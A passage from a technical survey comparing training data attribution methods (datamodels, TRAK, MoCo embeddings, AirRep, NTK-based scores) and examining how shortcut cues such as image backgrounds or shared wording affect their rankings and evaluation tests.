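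Like the yellow-square experiment, this test doesn't include a second pattern that the network ignores, so a method could succeed simply by matching visible patterns.

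## Which method better predicts the effect of removing training data?

Ordinary photographs have no planted shortcut, but researchers can still test a ranking by removing the highest-ranked images from the training set, retraining the network from scratch and checking whether its prediction changes. If the network learned from the puppy's pink neighbours to call it a dog, retraining without them should lower the puppy's dog score.

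### Removal and relabelling tests

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines the data support of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify that image on average. The average matters because networks trained on the same data can classify an image differently if they start from different random weights.

Testing every subset of 50,000 images is infeasible, so Ilyas and colleagues choose which images to remove using an attribution ranking. For each test image, they remove the 10 highest-ranked training images, then 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, and train 20 networks on the remaining images each time. They then estimate how many images must be removed for the average margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) to fall below zero. This number is an upper bound on the size of the data support, and a better ranking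 gives a smaller bound.

In a relabelling test, the highest-ranked images stay in the training set but get the label of the wrong class that scores highest for the test image. Changing a prediction this way takes far fewer images than removing them does. With their best rankings, Ilyas and colleagues could change the predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images they tried by removing about 250 training images per test image, or by relabelling 35.

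Relabelling is also weaker evidence of what the original network learned than removal is. If 30 dogs on pink backgrounds are relabelled "cat", a new network can learn that dogs on pink are cats. It would then label the puppy a cat even if the original network hadn't used the pink background. A method can therefore do well in this test by finding images that share any learnable cue with the test image. Removing images doesn't introduce a false rule of this kind.

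### The linear datamodeling score

Both tests use only the top of the ranking. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, propose a measure that uses all the scores, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each half its size, train networks on each subset, and record the output $f_j$ for the test input. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the actual and predicted outputs:

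$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f_j\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big)$$

Suppose a method gives four training images scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and four subsets of two images have summed scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1. If networks trained on these subsets give the test image dog scores of 6, 4, 5 and 1, the two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two subsets, and the rank correlation is 0.8. Park and colleagues train five networks on each of 100 subsets and average the correlation over 2,000 test inputs.

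The LDS and the removal test can give conflicting results for the same method. If ten training images are nearly identical, a random half of the training set contains at least one of them 99.9% of the time, so the LDS rarely measures the effect of removing all ten. A removal test can measure that effect, but it ignores the lower part of the ranking, so a method can do well on it without useful scores for the thousands of images that have small or harmful effects.

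### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel is a linear regression for a single test input. It predicts the network's output from a list of which training examples were present, and each example's fitted weight is its attribution. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. To fit datamodels for CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small ResNet-9 networks on random halves of the training set. Each took 17 seconds on an A100, or about two months in total on a single processor. Because the regression is fitted to the same kind of data that the LDS uses, Park and colleagues treat datamodels as an "oracle" for that score.

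TRAK approximates these results with far fewer networks. It computes the gradient of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ with respect to all the parameters, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It then treats the network near the end of training as a linear function of its parameters, an approximation also used in the neural tangent kernel. This reduces the problem to a logistic regression with gradients as inputs.

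A random projection shortens each gradient to a manageable length, such as 20,000 numbers for CIFAR-10. TRAK then uses a simplified version of a standard formula for how much a logistic regression's output would change without one training example:

$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

Here $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients of the test example and training example $i$, the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to example $i$'s correct label. Examples that the network fits confidently therefore receive little weight. TRAK repeats the calculation with several networks, each trained on a different random subset, and averages the results. For tasks with many classes, it also sets small scores to zero.

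The inverse matrix was essential. Leaving it out lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056 on a task with only cats and dogs. The matrix shrinks directions where the training gradients are large overall and enlarges those where they are small. A cue that thousands of images share therefore counts for less, which makes sense because removing any one of those images would change little. A rare cue counts for more, so using the matrix wouldn't necessarily move pink images down the puppy's list.

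### How the embedding baselines did

Ilyas and colleagues also built removal sets using the Euclidean distance between the last embeddings of a ResNet-9 trained with labels. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen with datamodels was enough to flip the prediction. With the best of the other methods, which included influence functions and TracIn as well as embeddings, it took more than 600. Averaging the embedding rankings of up to 1,000 networks made no noticeable difference, so noise from a single network doesn't fully explain why embeddings did worse than datamodels.

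Park and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the LDS, although they gave the embedding scores a negative sign when the labels differed. In a more controlled comparison, they replaced the gradients in TRAK with last embeddings and averaged both versions over 100 networks.

| Task | LDS with gradients | LDS with last embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| Cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 0.516 | 0.198 |
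| Matching questions with answers (BERT) | 0.589 | 0.195 |

The gradients clearly contain useful information that the last embeddings lack. But embeddings with TRAK's corrections still scored 0.120, higher than the 0.056 on CIFAR-10 for TracIn, which uses gradients from the whole network without those corrections. How a method processes its vectors therefore matters a great deal.

Nearest neighbours also did worse than TRAK in a removal test with CLIP. Park and colleagues trained CLIP models on captioned photographs, chose 100 new image–caption pairs, and removed 400 training examples for each pair. The normalised similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 when they removed TRAK's top examples, and by 0.11 when they removed the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own embedding space. For a caption about "a couple of animals", the nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, like the test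 image, while TRAK's top examples shared the phrase but did not always show giraffes.

### An embedding method that did well

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, got a very different result with a single embedding network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with MoCo, a self-supervised method that learns without class labels by matching altered versions of the same image. For each of 100 test images, they used this network to rank the training images by similarity to the test image. They then removed or relabelled the top-ranked images, trying up to 1,280, and trained ResNet-9 classifiers on the changed data, averaging five classifiers at each step.

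The table shows the LDS and the share of test images that flipped. Singla and colleagues plot the values missing from the table but do not give the numbers.

| Method | Networks | Flipped by removing up to 1,280 | Flipped by relabelling fewer than 30 | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo embeddings | 1 | 55% | 47% | 0.08 |
| TRAK | 20 | 28% | | 0.15 |
| TRAK | 100 | | 20% | 0.22 |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 31% | | 0.24 |
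| Datamodels | 300,000 | | 50% | 0.56 |

The advantage in the removal test is large, but it comes mostly from removing large sets of images. With fewer than 500 images removed, MoCo and the datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks each flipped the predictions for 23% of the test images, and TRAK with 20 networks did so for 16%. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks were still better at removal, and MoCo matched their set size for only 14 test images. MoCo and these datamodels were practically tied in the relabelling test, which might be expected if a method can do well on that test by using any shared cue.

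Singla and colleagues tested 30 ImageNet images using a downloaded MoCo network. Removing fewer than 16 training images flipped the prediction for 4 of them, and removing fewer than 130 flipped it for 16. TRAK needed much larger sets, but they ran it with only four networks because those already took 160 gigabytes of storage. Park and colleagues had used up to 100 networks on ImageNet and much longer gradient vectors.

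The set sizes for ImageNet are also doubtful. The researchers trained only one classifier per step, so an unlucky training run could change an image's predicted class by chance, and the search would then record a smaller set than it should have. This would happen fairly often with classifiers that are only 67% accurate, although earlier classifiers usually got the 30 images right. The same noise affects TRAK, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than the set sizes.

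MoCo's LDS was only as good as that of TRAK with five networks. To compute it at all, Singla and colleagues had to turn distances into scores, give other classes a negative sign, and set everything outside the top 5% to zero. They consider the LDS less useful for debugging than targeted removal. That is reasonable if someone wants to know which images a prediction depends on, but the low score shows that the distances are a poor guide to how much each image contributes. (Park and colleagues report higher scores for TRAK, such as 0.271 with 20 networks. They averaged five networks per subset, which reduces noise and may explain part of the difference.)

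### Why this method did better

One reason is that Singla and colleagues ranked only training images of the test image's own class. Removing images of vases will rarely make a network misclassify a dog, so including them in the ranking wastes some of the removals. The MoCo method did clearly worse when all classes were allowed. Ilyas and colleagues describe their embedding baseline as the closest training images overall, so the baseline may have been at a disadvantage.

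The results also depended on how the features were trained. When Singla and colleagues trained the same ResNet-9 architecture with MoCo and with class labels, the MoCo features gave smaller removal sets. Two of the three other self-supervised methods they tried also beat training with labels. Neural collapse is a plausible explanation, because it removes the differences within a class that are needed to rank its examples, but the researchers did not test this directly.

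They also replaced plain distance with an exemplar SVM, a linear classifier trained to separate the test image's embedding from those of all training images in its class. The training images closest to the test image's side of the boundary rank highest. This ranking emphasises whatever is unusual about the test image compared with its class, and it improved the removal sets. For the puppy, the unusual property could well be the pink background, so a method that does well in removal tests may display more background matches than plain distance would.

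Gradients did better than embeddings in some comparisons. Singla and colleagues tested the cosine similarity of loss gradients, which Hanawa and colleagues had recommended, on a ResNet-9 trained with labels. It beat the embeddings of a network trained with labels, even when those embeddings were used with the exemplar SVM. It was worse than MoCo overall but better at finding sets of fewer than 200 images, which are the easiest for a person to inspect.

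### Does visual similarity drive influence?

Singla and colleagues conclude that visually similar training images have the most impact on a prediction. Another possibility is that CIFAR-10 contains many near-duplicates, which would make the test unusually easy for a similarity method. To look for near-duplicates, Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators each test image with the ten training images that had the largest datamodel weights. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators judged that at least one training image came from the same scene. The true share could be higher, because annotators saw only ten candidates per test image.

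Near-duplicates can't explain most of the removal result. About ten of the 100 test images would have a training image from the same scene, but removing the training images MoCo selected flipped the predictions for 55. Near-duplicates should also help MoCo most when few images are removed, and gradient cosine did better in that case.

A more likely explanation is that the test favors methods that identify a whole group of related images. If the network learns the same thing from ten training images, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so a method that estimates individual effects may give all ten low scores. Even when a random half of the training set is missing, the chance that the other nine are all absent is only about 0.2%. A similarity method ranks all ten near the top because they resemble the test image, so the removal test removes them together. This would also explain how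 MoCo could do well on the removal test with such a low LDS.

The sets are also large, since 1,280 images are more than a quarter of a CIFAR-10 class. Removing that many similar dogs could, for example, leave a network with few images of small dogs facing the camera. A flip would then show that the prediction depends on images of this kind, but not which of their shared properties matter. Ilyas and colleagues also removed random images of the same class as a baseline, which at least shows how much of the effect comes from having fewer dogs.

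Singla and colleagues tried DreamSim, a measure trained to agree with people about which images look alike, and found that it predicted the effects no better than MoCo. The useful kind of similarity is evidently not just what people see. It doesn't seem specific to one network either, because features that MoCo had learned from ImageNet, with a different architecture, also worked well on CIFAR-10.

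The MoCo ranking never uses the classifier whose predictions it is supposed to explain, so it would fail Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test, as raw-input similarity did. Singla and colleagues present this independence as a strength because the ranking also worked for MobileNetV2, where it beat TRAK scores from 100 ResNet-9 networks. But the ranking would give the same explanation for the shape-driven and pink-driven networks described earlier.

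Datamodels have a milder form of the same limitation. Ilyas and colleagues stress that datamodels describe all the networks that a training procedure tends to produce, not one particular network. If half of the training runs produced a network that relied on pink and half produced one that relied on shape, a datamodel would describe the average of the two. Removal tests that average over newly trained networks share this limitation. A method can therefore accurately predict the effect of removing data and still miss a shortcut that only the network being studied relies on.

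Researchers could test the role of the background by removing 200 dogs on pink backgrounds in one run and 200 dogs of similar size and pose on other backgrounds in another. If only the first removal lowered the puppy's dog score, the background would be the likely reason. They could also remove images that share the puppy's pink background but not its label. None of the removal experiments described here isolates the effect of the background.

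### Shared wording in language models

In text, shared wording can act as a shortcut, as background colour can in images. Two passages may use the same words even if one had little effect on what the model learned to say about the other. Park and colleagues tested this with mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 1.56 million short abstracts and chose 50 facts that it could state only after fine-tuning. Annotations marked which abstracts express each fact.

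BM25, a search method that scores passages by shared words, was the best at finding those abstracts. Its mean reciprocal rank (1 divided by the rank of the first correct abstract, averaged over the facts) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. The methods ranked in a different order when the researchers removed the abstracts and fine-tuned the model again.

| Abstracts removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
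|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked by TRAK | 17,914 | 34% |
| Highest-ranked by BM25 | 18,146 | 10% |
| All that express the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The passages that looked most relevant were therefore not the ones the model depended on most. Park and colleagues suggest that a model could combine several other facts or learn from the form of a sentence. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean. The set of abstracts that express the facts is smaller than TRAK's, which may explain some of the difference, but BM25's set is slightly larger. Some of the fall in every row may be due to chance, because the researchers chose facts the fine-tuned model had answered correctly, and a new training run could miss a few anyway.

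Ordinary text similarity also performed poorly, with one exception, in a larger comparison by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on random subsets of four datasets. The table shows the LDS multiplied by 100.

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
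|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer embeddings of a language model | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |
| General text embeddings (GTE-Small) | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| Word overlap (TF-IDF) | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| Gradient influence (LoGra) | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| AirRep | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

On the first three datasets, the two ordinary kinds of embedding were almost useless. On SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe responses, general text embeddings and even word overlap did about as well as gradients. Perhaps unsafe responses share a vocabulary, so examples with similar wording also happen to have similar effects. The SafeRLHF result raises the average, which makes text similarity look more dependable than it is.

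AirRep, introduced by Sun and colleagues, is itself an embedding method. They start with the GTE-Small encoder and train it to predict the effects of training data. They first fine-tune the language model on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and record its loss on held-out examples. The encoder then learns to give a higher score to whichever of two subsets leads to a lower loss on a given held-out example. Within a subset, AirRep gives more weight to training examples with a large positive or negative similarity to the test example.

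Training the encoder while simply averaging the examples raised the LDS from 7.65 to 19.82, slightly above LoGra. Weighting the examples added another 6.41 points. Ordinary text embeddings therefore do poorly largely because of what they were trained to represent, and a similarity score can match gradient-based methods if its embeddings are trained on a suitable task. However, AirRep has an advantage in this comparison because its training objective closely resembles the LDS. Sun and colleagues evaluated it on separate data, but they have tested it only on fine-tuning, not on the much larger initial training of language models.

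Their results also give a new reason to distrust tests of class agreement, because two methods can be equally good at finding examples of the right kind and differ greatly in how well they predict the effect of training on them. They adapted Hanawa and colleagues' class test by checking whether the top-ranked training example came from the same source or task as the test example. On Tulu, which combines 12 sources, general text embeddings and a smaller version of LoGra both passed 76.6% of the time, but their LDS values were 1.14 and 10.16, respectively.

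Like the MoCo ranking, AirRep's scores don't depend on which model a user wants to explain. Sun and colleagues used one encoder, trained on the behaviour of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, for models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it did about as well as the best gradient methods. This saves a lot of computation, but the scores can't reveal a shortcut that only some of those models use.

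## Can neural tangent kernel attributions be dominated by shortcuts too?

Unlike the MoCo and AirRep rankings, NTK attribution uses gradients from the network it explains, so it can reflect that network's own shortcuts. If the network relies on the background, two images with the same background will tend to have similar gradients, and background matches may fill the top of the ranking. In theory, this is likely to be common, because the same kernel also determines which features a network learns first.

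### Patterns that training fits at different speeds

Suppose there are four training images: a dog on pink, a vase on pink, a dog on grass and a vase on grass. The NTK similarity between two images increases by 5 if they share a background and by 0.5 if they share an object. A pattern assigns one number to each image. For example, the background pattern assigns +1 to images on pink and −1 to images on grass.

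Applying the kernel to a pattern replaces each image's number with a sum of all four numbers, each weighted by how similar its image is to the one being updated. For the dog on pink, the background pattern gives 5.5 + 5 − 0.5 − 0 = 10. The kernel also multiplies the other three numbers by 10. A pattern that the kernel only rescales is called an eigenvector of the kernel, or an eigenfunction if it also covers new images, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The object pattern, +1 for dogs and −1 for vases, has an eigenvalue of only 1.

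The eigenvalue sets the speed of learning. The fixed-kernel approximation treats the NTK as constant during training. If the outputs start at zero and the loss is the squared error, then after time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$, the network has fitted this share of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$:

$$1 - e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

When $\eta t = 0.3$, the share is 95% for an eigenvalue of 10 and 26% for an eigenvalue of 1.

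A large eigenvalue affects the predictions only if the labels contain its pattern. If dogs are labeled +1 and vases −1, the labels of the dog and the vase on each background cancel out. The labels of these four images therefore contain none of the background pattern, and training never fits it.

Suppose there are ten dogs, nine of them on pink, and ten vases, nine of them on grass. The kernel has an eigenvector that is almost the pure background pattern, with an eigenvalue of about 53. Another eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of about 1.7, mainly picks out the two exceptions, the dog on grass and the vase on pink. At $\eta t = 0.1$, a dog on pink scores 0.86 but the dog on grass scores −0.44, so the network classifies it as a vase. By $\eta t = 3$, both scores are close to 1. The network learns the background first, but after long training it no longer depends on the background.

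### Why a common cue keeps its influence

Trained networks often keep relying on backgrounds, and Lim, Kim and Moon offer an explanation in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (NeurIPS 2025). They analyse linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, so in the wide limit the NTK is proportional to the dot product of the inputs. Their data form round Gaussian clusters, which the labels nearly separate. The clusters that show the shortcut contain most of the data.

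Let cluster $k$ hold a share $\pi_k$ of the data, with its centre at $\mu_k$, and let $\bar\sigma^2$ be the average variance within clusters. If the centres are at right angles to each other, the feature that points towards cluster $k$ has the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = \bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$$

Larger clusters therefore have larger eigenvalues, and training fits their features sooner. After training with the squared-error loss, the weight of that feature in the output (apart from its sign) is

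$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

With centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data has an eigenvalue of 0.55 and a weight of 0.82, while a cluster with 5% of the data has an eigenvalue of 0.15 and a weight of 0.33. If the variance were zero, both weights would be 1. The formula for the weights holds without the fixed-kernel approximation, because it describes the best linear function for the data, however the network learns it.

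Centres at right angles are an awkward assumption here, since it means that dogs on pink have nothing in common with dogs on grass. Lim and colleagues' approach also covers clusters that share cues. Suppose the object cue is +1 for dogs and −1 for vases, the background cue is +1 for pink and −1 for grass, and both come with random noise. As before, the background matches the label for 90% of the images. The best linear function then has these weights:

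| Variance of the noise | Weight of the object | Weight of the background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Without noise, the object cue identifies every label and the background adds nothing, as in the example with twenty images. Noise makes the object cue less certain, so the background then helps to predict the label. Relying on the background is sensible for the training data and only becomes a problem when dogs appear on other backgrounds.

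Puli and colleagues had earlier attributed shortcuts mainly to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for increasing its margins even when its predictions are correct. The debiasing method SD counteracts this with a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}f(x)^2$ on the output. Lim and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, the relative weights of the features approach those for the squared-error loss, where the common cue already has too much influence. Adding the penalty to the squared-error loss leaves the relative weights unchanged. Large margins therefore can't be the only cause of shortcuts, although a moderate penalty might still help.

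### Tests beyond linear networks

To test more realistic networks, Lim and colleagues use two measures of a labelling $g$, which assigns +1 or −1 to each image. Predictability is the average product of $g$ and the true label. (For a labelling that is right 95% of the time, this formula gives 0.90, but they list 0.95, so their figures seem to be shares of matching labels.) Availability measures how far the labelling lies along patterns with large eigenvalues:

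$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

Here $K$ is the table of NTK similarities and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the four images above, labelling by background has an availability of 0.67 and labelling by object 0.07. Giving every image the same label has the highest availability, at 0.74.

The clearest results come from handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time. In a two-layer ReLU network, the availability of the colour labelling exceeded that of the true labels by an average of 0.098 over five runs, with a spread of 0.013. In a similar test with a patch in the image corner, availability rose with patch size. Heat maps for a small convolutional network also linked the patterns with the largest eigenvalues to the patch and, in photographs of birds, to the background.

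The evidence from a ResNet-18 is weaker. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to recognise the birds in Waterbirds, where 95% of the training waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the training landbirds on land. They used the network's test predictions to derive a "shortcut label" that counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is one and appears on water. The shortcut label matched 83% of the test predictions, compared with 82% for the true labels. Its availability was also higher than that of the true labels, by about 0.018 with the squared-error loss.

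However, the two labellings agree on 98.7% of the training images, so they would differ on only six or seven of the 500 images used to measure availability. The shortcut labelling also labels some waterbirds as landbirds, which already make up about 78% of the data. This makes the labelling more uniform, and a uniform labelling can have high availability for reasons unrelated to backgrounds.

A network can rely on a cue even when that cue has low availability, as Lim and colleagues found. When they shrank the birds in the images and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the network's test predictions followed the background more closely than the bird. But the pure background labelling had a lower availability than the true labels throughout training. They explain that the network had first learned to call everything a landbird, which was also a shortcut.

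Another of their experiments suggests that the NTK does follow changes in what a network relies on. They trained ResNet-18s to distinguish cats from dogs, with 95% of the cats dark and 95% of the dogs light. In a network trained from scratch, the shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true labels both early and late in training, and the predictions depended on the shortcut. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the true labels had higher availability and the predictions followed them more closely.

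### Easy features and predictive features

Lampinen and colleagues showed that simple features can dominate an embedding. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (ICLR 2024), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) asked when such features also dominate the decision. They generated inputs from two hidden features and separately varied two properties: predictivity, how often a feature's sign matches the label, and availability, how easily a network can extract the feature. Availability here is a property of the data, while Lim and colleagues calculate theirs from the kernel. To make a feature more available, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues multiplied its contribution to the input by a constant.

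They then recorded the trained network's decisions on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They measured reliance on the shortcut as how closely these decisions followed the shortcut feature minus how closely they followed the other feature. Using a correlated feature can be the right choice, so they subtracted the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier. The result, the shortcut bias, lies between −1 and 1.

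Some networks relied more on a feature that was easier to extract but less predictive, and one had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias increased with depth. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce one. In a version with images, each feature determined the colour of a shape, and the shape's size determined how available the feature was. A ResNet18 relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive, which fits the earlier argument that a background's area gives it an advantage.

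Hermann and colleagues use the NTK of a wide two-layer network to explain the role of nonlinearity. With linear units, the network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their availability. With ReLU units, it favours the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the multiplier and $\mu_i$ grows with predictivity. For features that predict the label correctly 90% and 85% of the time, $\mu$ is about 1.28 and 1.04. The network should therefore favour the less predictive feature once its multiplier is more than 1.24 times the other's.

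The theory predicts which feature the network favours but not how strongly. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the alignment measure, so it may be very small. The proof also assumes little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The experiments are better evidence that the bias can be large.

Hermann and colleagues find that linear networks have little bias, while Lim and colleagues find that linear networks rely on shortcuts. These results can both be true because the baselines differ. Lim and colleagues count all the influence of the common cue, including the amount that the training data justify, while Hermann and colleagues subtract that amount. Only influence beyond that amount requires a nonlinear network.

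Hermann and colleagues also found excess reliance on shortcuts in photographs. They trained ResNet18s on Waterbirds images, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99%. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the background conflicted with the bird fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy on these images. Background colour can therefore affect a network's decisions as well as its similarity scores.

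### Deleting training images that carry the cue

*Text‑Guided Data Attribution* (2025), a workshop paper, presents the influence of shortcuts on NTK attribution as a weakness to correct. To make a classifier rely less on an easy cue, its method first uses existing metadata or a vision-language model to annotate a small validation set and describe the bias in text, for example as "bird in front of water". It then deletes training images that match the description and have strongly harmful NTK attribution scores, and retrains the network. A journal version, *An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution* (Shubham, Sastry and Ap, 2026), reports higher accuracy than existing attribution-based methods, both on average and on the worst group of images.

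Even correct scores could mislead this kind of deletion if they reflect a shortcut. If 95% of the validation images have the usual background, training images with that background will help most of them and look valuable on average. The method can still use the text description to identify suspect images. But better accuracy after deletion doesn't show that the scores were faithful, because many of the same images could have been identified from the text alone. To measure what the NTK contributes, one would compare the method with deleting an equal number of images that match the text but have average scores.

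The description also has to include the right cue. A vision-language model might describe water backgrounds well but miss the compression artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, use the shortcut's effect on attribution scores as a signal. Their method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), removes training examples that cause a model to fail on minority groups. If the groups are unlabelled, it computes TRAK scores for the validation set, splits the images along the main directions in which those scores vary, and uses the splits in place of group labels. This only works if the scores reflect the shortcut.

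### When a cue-dominated ranking is misleading

If the network's decision depends on pink, a ranking full of pink images is faithful, as the pink vase was for the toy network that relied on pink. The fault is then in the model rather than the explanation. But the NTK can also rank pink images first when the decision doesn't depend on pink.

This happens with the four balanced images. The kernel ranks the vase on pink above the dog on grass for a dog on pink, by 5 points to 0.5, but the fully trained network ignores the background. In terms of eigenfunctions $\phi_i$, the similarity is

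$$k(x, x') = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x')$$

The labels don't appear in this formula. In the fixed-kernel approximation, they determine how the network uses each pattern but can't reduce an unused pattern's share of the similarity. The kernels of real networks change during training, and weaker backward signals can then reduce the contribution of a cue that doesn't affect the output. The approximation is therefore probably too pessimistic, but it shows that gradients alone don't guarantee faithful attributions.

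Gradient size can cause the same problem. The trace NTK's normalisation keeps images with large gradients from dominating the ranking, but a single cue can still dominate an image's gradient.

For example, in a single-layer linear network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. Let the object cue be +1 for a dog and −1 for a vase, and the background cue +3 for pink and −3 for grass. A dog on pink, (1, 3), then has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a vase on pink, (−1, 3), and −0.8 to a dog on grass, (1, −3). If the background values are +1/3 and −1/3 instead, the two similarities swap. A linear network trained to convergence on the balanced images gives the background zero weight in both cases and makes the same predictions, so the scale of the background cue changes the neighbours even though the cue has no influence on the decision.

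The approximations behind the kernel can fail as well. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) notes that the standard theory uses the NTK at random initialisation, while people usually fine-tune language models from pretrained weights. The paper cites evidence that kernel models built from the pretrained weights perform similarly to fine-tuning, but similar performance doesn't imply reliance on the same cues. *Influence Malleability in Linearized Attention* (Miñoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) found that a simplified form of attention, the operation language models use to combine information across a text, does not approach its infinite-width NTK even in very wide networks. An attribution computed from that limit could describe a different model from the one in use.

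Most methods also compute the kernel only at the end of training, while a network may have learned a shortcut near the beginning. In the example with twenty images, the background pattern was almost fully fitted by $\eta t = 0.1$. Early training steps tend to change the outputs most, because the errors are still large. If the kernel changes later, its final version can understate the influence of the images from which the network learned to use the background, though it may still describe what the trained network responds to.

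In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues make a related criticism of influence functions. They argue that these methods don't account for the optimiser's bias towards some solutions over others, or for training in several stages. Methods that follow the training steps, which they call unrolling, address these problems but are computationally demanding. If a network is pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another, it could learn a shortcut during pretraining, and a ranking of only the fine-tuning images could not include the source of that shortcut.

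Gradient methods also pick up surface cues in text. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used attribution to find training examples that made a language model behave harmfully. Influence functions often favoured groups of examples about legal frameworks or tax terms because such words appeared in the prompt. These attributions could be accurate for the response as a whole, since it may well depend on the prompt's subject, but still be poor evidence of what caused the harmful behaviour. Replacing the legal terms and checking whether the behaviour persists would help to distinguish the effect of the subject from the cause of the harm.
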